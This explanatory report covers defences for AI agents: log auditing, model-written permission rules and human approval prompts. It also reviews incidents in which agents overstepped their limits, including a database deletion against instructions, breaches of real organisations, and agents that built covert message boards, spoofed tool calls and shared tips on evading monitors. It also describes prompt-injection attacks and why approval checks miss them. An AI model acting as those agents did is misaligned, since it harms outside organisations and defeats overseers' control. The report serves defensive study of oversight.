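Removing suspect text worked well here, although text filters had done badly against Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker. It was much better at stopping planted orders (2.4% succeeded) than false statements about the current situation (12.1%), which often look like ordinary business information. A firm that wants protection against both kinds of attack has good reason to combine a filter with limits on tool calls.

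### Reviewing selected actions

Log review can catch harmful actions that the rules permit, but having a language model read every entry is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a cheaper method in October. It applies simple rules to each pending action and the log so far to select risky actions. Some rules match a single action, such as a certain kind of command, and others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then reviews each selected action alongside the earlier entries. If the model flags the action, the software blocks it and stops the agent.

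The researchers used recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a set of 356 simulated office tasks. Some involve malicious requests, and in others an agent does harm by carrying out an innocent request carelessly. The final test had 81 harmful and 68 safe runs, from tasks the researchers hadn't used to tune the system.

| | Review every action | Review selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs detected | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 59 of 81 (72.8%) |
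| False alarms on safe runs | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) |
| Reviews per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, so selective review saved about 69% of the cost, but it missed seven more harmful runs overall than full review. Full review caught ten runs that selective review missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, which the log recorded accurately by element number but without the button's text, so the rules had nothing to match. In the other five, the model reviewed the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

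The detection rate also includes some accidental detections. Anthropic's safety systems sometimes blocked Claude from reading a log that contained harmful material, and the researchers counted each block as an alarm. Of the 59 detections, 14 rested on a block alone. Without them, the rate could be as low as 55.6%.

False alarms could be the bigger problem in daily use, when nearly all runs are safe. If 100 of a firm's 10,000 runs were harmful, selective review would catch about 73 of them and raise about 580 false alarms at the rates in the table, so about one alarm in nine would be real. Every false alarm also stops an agent during legitimate work. The false alarm rate was 24.2% on a separate validation set. At that rate, the firm would get about 2,400 false alarms.

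These figures come from fairly clear-cut cases, because the researchers kept only runs that a rule-based checker and a model acting as judge had both labelled safe or both labelled harmful. They also replayed old runs, so an agent could not try another route after a block. In two simulations that they ran themselves, the system caught all 20 attacks with no false alarms in 20 harmless runs, and used over 80% fewer tokens than full review. However, the harmless runs contained few legitimate sensitive operations that the system might have wrongly flagged.

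### Rules written by people and by models

Progent uses a model to write its rules because writing them by hand for every task would take far too long for an agent with varied work. On AgentDojo, the first set of generated rules reduced the attack success rate to 2.5% with no later changes, and automatic updates reduced it to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues tried several models as rule writers, and all kept the rate below 5%.

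In the same experiments, attacks succeeded less often when people wrote or reviewed the rules. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo when a person reviewed the initial rules and every proposal to loosen them. Hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate on ASB from 3.9% to zero. Most of the generated rules' failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Shi and colleagues doubted that a person could tell these tools apart without already knowing which to trust.

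However, this compares a model with an ideal person. Shi and colleagues assumed a highly security-aware reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject any malicious address. A real accounts manager might not recognise the address as malicious. At least the reviewer's workload was small, since only 6% of updates widened the agent's permissions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises hand-written rules because people make mistakes writing them, and model-updated rules because a model may loosen them after reading planted text. Progent's solver detects the loosening, but this helps only if whoever approves the change rejects it.

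Uchibeke cites two other measurements. In ceLLMate, which restricts agents that use a web browser, leading models chose the right policy more than 94% of the time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes PCAS, which checks each call against rules in a formal logic language. PCAS raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%, with no violations in the monitored runs. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary administrator would get a rule wrong, so there is still no fair comparison between people and models.

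A sensible arrangement is for people to set a few fixed limits and let a model write narrower rules within them. Progent supports this, and the model's rules can't override a fixed prohibition there. *ActPlane* (2026) applies the same idea in a computer's operating system. An attacker who controls the agent while it writes its own rules can weaken those rules, but not the ones the agent inherited. The furniture maker could set the £10,000 ceiling and the check against the supplier file as fixed limits, then let a model decide which approved tools each task needs.

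### Mistakes without an attacker

Most of these experiments measure an agent under attack, but a firm may lose more money to ordinary errors. The invoice agent could pay a bill twice or misread £480 as £4,800. A utility score barely captures such errors, because giving up on an invoice and paying the wrong supplier would normally both count as a job not completed, although the second costs far more.

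OpenAgentSafety includes careless harm, but Zhang, Yang and Xu give a single detection rate for careless and malicious cases together. That rate doesn't show whether their auditor is good at spotting a suspicious request but poor at noticing a duplicate payment, or the reverse.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues wrote their own cases and adapted other people's defences to them, while Shi and colleagues chose which AgentDojo attacks to leave out and which tools to allow in advance. Such choices are hard to avoid, but they help explain why the same system can look excellent in one paper and nearly useless in another. The choice of model has a similar effect. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence at all, so almost any defence would have appeared to work.

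A firm can get more relevant figures by testing its rules on its own past work. The furniture maker could replay last year's invoices in a test account, including the duplicates, misprints and disputed bills, and count how many wrong payments its rules stop and how many correct ones they delay.

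## Do people's approvals catch bad actions?

The furniture maker's policy holds large payments until the accounts manager approves them, which protects the firm only if she notices and refuses bad ones. In recent experiments, people approved a large share of the bad actions agents proposed.

### Forms of approval

A person can approve an agent's work in four ways, and each has its own blind spot.

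| Form | At the furniture maker | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | The manager allows one payment of £4,800 to one account | A bad request among many routine ones |
| A plan | She agrees that the agent will match this week's invoices to orders and pay those that match | A wrong amount or account in a later call |
| A class of actions | She allows all payments under £1,000 to known suppliers | A harmful payment that fits the description |
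| By exception | The agent works alone, and she steps in when software flags something or she notices a problem | Anything that nobody notices in time |

Products often mix these forms. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person for a yes or no, or hand the call back so that the person can change its arguments. Handing it back helps when only the amount of a payment is wrong, because after a refusal the agent would have to guess again.

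*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. If the agent does something irreversible before it asks, the person is notified but has no control. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use drafts, dry runs and recycle bins where possible, so that the person can still intervene.

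Approving a whole class of actions at once saves the most time, but people often do it just to get rid of the prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents before an experiment. Thirteen used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully.

### What the approver needs to see

Suppose the furniture maker tells its agent to send only summary totals to the outside auditor. A line planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then requests approval to send it to the auditor. The tool is on the list, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the instruction.

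The example comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They distinguish a local violation, which a reviewer can recognise from the call itself, from a cumulative one, which depends on earlier steps. A payment to a forbidden account is local, while the auditor's file is cumulative. They propose that an approval prompt show four things:

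- the user's original instruction, word for word;
- the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the enforcement software's record and not from the agent's description;
- the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps, such as "this file contains full invoice rows and will go to the auditor";
- links to the log entries that support that statement, with any gaps marked as gaps.

Current approval prompts often show little of what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files. For instance, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script.

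The enforcement point also has to make sure that the approved call is the one that runs. It can compute a fingerprint of the whole call when it shows the prompt and again just before running the call. If the two differ, it should ask for approval again. The fingerprint has to cover the contents of any attached file or script, because otherwise the agent could rewrite report.csv after the manager had approved sending it. Each approval should work only once and expire quickly. The enforcement point should also repeat its other checks before acting, because a clerk, for example, might have paid the bill by hand while the request was waiting.

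### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose a large company's agents produce 10,000 approval requests a day and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each. That adds up to about 42 hours of review every day, which would take six people working on nothing else for seven hours each.

Fifteen seconds is close to the time people spend on a request when they see only a short description of it. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with only that description, and 38.6 seconds when reviewers also saw the exact arguments, the original instruction and the full history. At the slower speed, 10,000 requests would take about 107 hours and the company would need sixteen reviewers.

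A company can hire more reviewers, require approval for fewer actions, or accept that people will barely look at the requests. If it doesn't choose, the last is likely. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to approving many requests without much thought when in a rush.

### Anthropic's measurements of Claude

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Anthropic, which measured its own products and has a commercial interest in people trusting them to work alone.

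Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed a setting that didn't suit them. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

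Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, which is plausible. But the most common reasons for interrupting were that Claude needed missing technical context or corrections (32%) or that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so the interruption rate can't show how often users stop a dangerous action. Interrupting Claude also can't undo an email it has already sent.

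The researchers also sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' own software, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, if the company with 10,000 daily requests asked only about irreversible actions, it would have 80 prompts a day, which would take less than an hour even at 38.6 seconds each. The true share for any one company could be very different, because Claude assigned the labels, often with little context, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

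### A classifier in place of the approver

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the results that tools return, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

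In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

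According to the same article, users accepted 93% of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, so they seem to think more carefully about a plan than about a single command, although many of those rejections may have been about preferences rather than danger.

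Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, described in the same announcement. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers caught just six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both checks together would hardly have helped.

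The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose live database was at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Each tester saw only one dangerous command. A classifier may catch a clearly dangerous command more easily than a wrong payment that looks normal.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions included a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was serious enough to damage a live system. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

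### Independent experiments

Other researchers have found higher detection rates than Anthropic did, but the rates were still too low for a person to be the only safeguard. Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each 12 requests from an agent, half of which violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
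|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The original instruction and full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers clearly approved fewer bad requests when they had more information. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, it reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either display. People would probably do worse at work, because a reviewer who expects one bad request in a thousand is less alert than one who sees a bad request half the time.

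*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Yan registered the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

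One group allowed or denied each of the 18 actions, and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model automatically allowed eight routine actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people more careful, but the experiment simulated a day in a few minutes, which is probably too short for fatigue to build up.

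A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, marking each one "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. It isn't clear why they approved so many. Yan also added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

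Overreach in this study wasn't always harmful. Of the 34 people who had to decide on every action, 30 allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome, but only 12 let it read their bank transactions. The blocking rates therefore measure how strictly people kept the assistant to its task, which only partly reflects how well they protected themselves.

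Checking finished work is difficult too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants worked with the agent to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items added to a food order, although the basket contained two. The researchers later designed a display that helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people using it missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

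In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers often missed hidden defects but readily spotted faulty code when something visibly failed. Approvers rarely see such a failure, because they review requests before anything has gone wrong.

Supervision helps in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites designed to manipulate them, for example by preselecting unwanted options. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising an agent. They often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, which protected them even if they hadn't identified the trick. But they also focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

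### Medication alerts

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Prescribing software may warn a doctor about an allergy or a dangerous drug interaction, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. A major reason was fatigue from alerts that were irrelevant, not serious or repeated.

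Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Nanji and colleagues, in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. The researchers judged about half of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate. For example, a doctor may override a drug-interaction alert because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years.

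Sorting alerts by severity seems to help. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One showed every alert the same way. The other made the most severe alerts impossible to override and showed the mildest without interrupting the doctor. Doctors at the second hospital accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at the first. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that people take a prompt more seriously when fewer trivial ones interrupt them.

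The lesson about volume probably applies to agents too, since both kinds of prompt interrupt busy people and most turn out to be unnecessary. The override rate doesn't carry over, because the two decisions differ. A doctor who dismisses an alert is defending her own decision about a patient she knows, and a pharmacist or nurse may still catch an error. Someone approving an agent's action is judging software's decision, often without knowing how the software reached it, and the action may run as soon as she clicks.

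Unlike drug interactions, AI agents may also try to deceive the people reviewing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. An agent can also repeat a refused request with little effort.

### Fewer prompts or a named approver?

The case for fewer prompts is that people have limited attention and currently spend most of it on harmless requests. Software can do much of the checking. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces which files an agent's output came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, one agent carried out violations in 5.0% of cases, down from 43.3%. None of the prompts they gave human reviewers did as well, although the researchers wrote the test cases themselves.

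But showing people fewer prompts won't by itself make them reliable at catching bad actions. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Yan's participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18. The remaining prompts also have to show people what will happen if they approve, and people need time to check.

One reason to have a named approver is that a person can do things software can't. The finance director can decide that the firm will accept a risky contract, but a classifier can only predict whether she would. Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes on this kind of question. A person may also know something that isn't in any file, such as that a supplier is about to go bankrupt. And if a payment is wrong, the firm and its supplier need someone who can be held responsible, which is one reason some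 AI laws require human oversight.

A named person's approval is a weak safeguard if that person has no real chance to judge the request. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the firm claims in its policy. The approver can then be blamed for a decision she didn't really make.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because grave actions are usually a small share of the total. The best policy is probably to require a named person's approval for each grave action, let software decide the routine ones, and never rely on the approver to catch anything a rule could catch. The furniture maker should still compare the account number with the supplier file before the manager sees the request. If an agent produces more grave requests than people can examine properly, the firm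 should slow the agent down or take the tool away. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The approver should also gain nothing from approving quickly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating the person who oversees an agent from those who benefit from its output. At the furniture maker, the buyer waiting for the timber shouldn't approve the payment for it.

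A firm can test its approvers by planting bad requests, as both *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommend. The furniture maker could occasionally send the manager a payment with the wrong amount and have the software block it whatever she decides. Someone who catches only half of such requests would catch five in a row about 3% of the time, so even a few tests are informative. The firm should also track how long she takes and how often she refuses or corrects a request. If she approves £4,800 payments in two seconds, she can't have opened the matching orders.

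## What have incidents shown about logs and tool access?

Between July 2025 and July 2026, AI agents deleted a company's live database, broke into Hugging Face and three other organisations, and opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. Because nobody had approved these actions in advance, the agents' access determined how much damage they did, and discovering it depended on who was reading the logs.

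| Incident | First harmful action | The agent's operator found out | The affected organisation found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a database | July 2025 | Within days, from the user | Soon afterwards, while using the agent | July 2025, by the user |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | By 13 July, from its own systems | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
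| Claude models breach three organisations | April 2026 (the earliest) | 24 July | 27 July, from Anthropic (one could not be reached) | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent opens files on a Medicare portal | June 2026 | August | 10 September, from OpenAI | 24 September |

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had entered Hugging Face, and Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to find its earliest case. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found out, while Anthropic took three days to tell the victims in its cases. The Australian government heard nothing for at least ten days after OpenAI's discovery, a delay that better logging wouldn't have shortened.

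Some of the longer delays before discovery happened because an agent had wider access than anyone intended, some because nobody read the record, and others because the record of an important step was missing.

### Access wider than anyone intended

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build a business application and had told it to make no further changes. By his account, the agent then deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. He soon noticed and published parts of the conversation. The agent said it had deleted the data and told him he couldn't restore it, but he could.

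Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was only text in a conversation, and no control enforced it. The agent's permission to work on the program also let it change live data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

In Anthropic's case, the people who set the limits were mistaken about them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into fictional companies on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment.

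Three models got into real organisations this way:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. In four separate runs it took credentials or reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in each run that the company was real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure.
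- An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic considers these incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had good reason at first to think everything was simulated. That seems fair for much of what happened, but less so for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company. Either way, a firm can't rely on an agent to notice that its permissions are wrong and stop, because only one of the three models stopped when it noticed.

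### Records that nobody read

Anthropic had transcripts of all these runs, but neither it nor Irregular was monitoring the logs during the tests. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and started a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It had identified the three incidents by the next day.

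The search therefore took about two days, but the earliest evidence had gone unread for roughly three months before that. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the breaches themselves, so without the transcripts they might never have found out.

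According to Fortune (2026), the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. The researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, which exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. Roughly half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page. The wiki's edit history is a public log kept by the tool's owner, so outsiders could study the agents' activity without OpenAI's help.

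### Warnings that people set aside

OpenAI's staff looked at some of the evidence before the attack on Hugging Face. In ExploitGym, the test under way at the time, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had tools such as a command line and could install software packages through an internal package service. They weren't supposed to have internet access, and the tests didn't require them to communicate with one another.

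Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents looking for another way to pass turned the package service into a shared message board. They also used it to reach the internet, where they collected login credentials that other people had left exposed. At Hugging Face, they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process data sets, obtained further credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories.

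The warnings had begun two months earlier, during training and earlier tests:

- **12 May:** An agent posts the first known message on the board, asking for a missing file.
- **26 May:** Agents reach the internet through the package service. Around this time, one of OpenAI's internal teams observes both the message board and forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find the message board, but the on-call staff advise that the run doesn't need to stop.
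- **5 July:** After the package service fails, responders discover that agents have gained administrator access to it. They take it offline and rebuild it with tighter restrictions.
- **7 July:** Cyber evaluations resume.
- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board.
- **11 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face.

People saw serious warnings about six weeks and two weeks before the attack. They responded with a rebuild on 5 July, but they treated the problem mainly as a flaw in one service, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board. Another alert alone might not have changed that. Someone also needed the authority to stop the tests and a clear rule about when to do so.

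OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. Responders who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for and gives no false alarm rate.

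### Missing records and missing names

Hugging Face itself detected the attack and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The daily totals come to 17,613, according to a summary on Philipp Dubach's website. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it announced the intrusion on 16 July.

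The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It made the connection only on 20 July, while investigating a 19 July alert about its own systems. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

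The records were split between Hugging Face, which had the record of what happened on its servers, and OpenAI, which knew from its own records who did it. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues examined would have helped only if every request had carried one. These agents used other people's credentials and relayed requests through outside services, so an identifier would probably have been lost.

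In the Medicare case, the affected organisation seems to have had even less information. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public medical spending. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers on several Australian government websites, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

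Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the late notice and said investigators would also examine why the government's systems hadn't detected the breach. Emails and texts covered by Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays and worries within the government too. The failure to detect the access could mean that the portal kept no useful record or that nobody checked it. If there is no such record, the government can't independently confirm what OpenAI says about the patient records.

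### What METR could and could not reconstruct

The attack on Hugging Face left more evidence than any other incident here, and an outside team examined it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the team's six days of work for METR on OpenAI's premises. The team focused on 7 to 13 July. It had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Many entries were fragments of larger files, and the team pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

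Investigators established from the logs that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace assignments from one agent to another and identify the agent that coordinated much of the early work. They could also study motives, and found that most agents seemed to want information about the software that would score their tests. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did so.

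To check whether the records were complete, the team took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one, much like matching the invoice agent's log against the firm's bank statement. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but parts of many transcripts were missing, so they had the actual record for a little over 90% of it.

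Several things remained uncertain:

- **Times.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The team estimated these and checked the method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
- **Lost activity.** When the software reset an agent's environment, it could wipe recent entries from the transcript. Some agents also communicated through other services, which the main data didn't cover.
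- **False entries.** The 96 or more transcripts with spoofed tool calls contained only small and fairly obvious tests of the technique. The team found no larger deception, but successful tampering could have been invisible to them.
- **Later changes.** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access that might have let them edit it. The team thought material changes unlikely but couldn't rule them out.

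The two investigations also seem to disagree about the spoofed calls. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They used about $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided free, and few firms could afford an investigation on this scale. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The researchers couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Even after this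 investigation, they were less confident in their findings than they would have been about a simpler incident.

The terms of the investigation set further limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, although the team says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it notes. The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how well it responded. The account of the ignored warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

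### Would a closed list have helped?

Pre-authorisation would have helped most in the Replit case, provided it was specific enough. A list of approved tools that included "database tool" would have allowed the deletion. Lemkin would have kept his data if the agent had been able to change only a development copy, or if the enforcement point had refused all changes during the freeze. Replit's decision to separate the databases imposes the first kind of restriction.

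In Anthropic's tests, a list of approved tools would have done little to prevent the breaches, because an agent needs a command line or something equally general to take part in a hacking exercise. A list of approved network destinations that included only the simulated machines would have stopped all three breaches. But Anthropic and Irregular already believed the environment was isolated, so testing the list would have been more important than writing it. One attempt to open an outside website from inside the test environment would probably have exposed the mistake.

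OpenAI had something closer to a working closed list. The agents in the ExploitGym runs had no direct internet access, and the package service was one of very few things they could reach. The list failed because an approved service had flaws that let agents do much more than install packages. A stricter version could have offered a fixed set of packages and no way to store files or fetch anything from outside. OpenAI initially gave agents shared credentials for the service, and later removed the service from this research environment. A large commercial package server is also unlikely to meet Anderson's requirement that it be small enough to test completely.

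Pre-authorisation looks least likely to have helped in the Medicare case. An agent researching public medical spending has a good reason to visit a Medicare statistics site, so a list of approved websites might well have included it. Limiting the agent to reading data wouldn't have helped either, because opening a file counts as reading. The portal's operators were better placed than the agent's operator to know which files were public, and the portal should have refused the request. OpenAI could still have barred its agents from trying to get past a refusal, but software can't always tell such attempts from an ordinary search.

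A simple block on edits would probably have worked on the German wiki. Agents that need the web only to look things up don't need to edit pages, and an enforcement point can block most edits without interpreting their content.

### How often do agents do this?

Published incidents can't answer this question, because they are a selected sample. A breach becomes public only if somebody notices it, connects it to an agent and decides to disclose it. Hugging Face noticed its attackers, but the organisations that Claude breached didn't. Anthropic found those breaches by searching its transcripts after OpenAI disclosed an incident. A company that keeps good logs and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that does neither. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, which came nine days apart, show that the risk is real but don't establish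 an industry pattern.

Researchers can calculate a rate from tests because they know how many runs there were. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 122 runs of its cyber tests. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8.2%. With so few runs, the underlying rate for these tests could plausibly be from about 4% to 14%, even if the runs were independent.

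In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs led to a breach, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate is thousands of times lower than the institute's, but Claude isn't necessarily that much safer than the agents in the institute's tests. Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real organisations, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action on the internet. The tasks and the opportunities to misbehave also differed.

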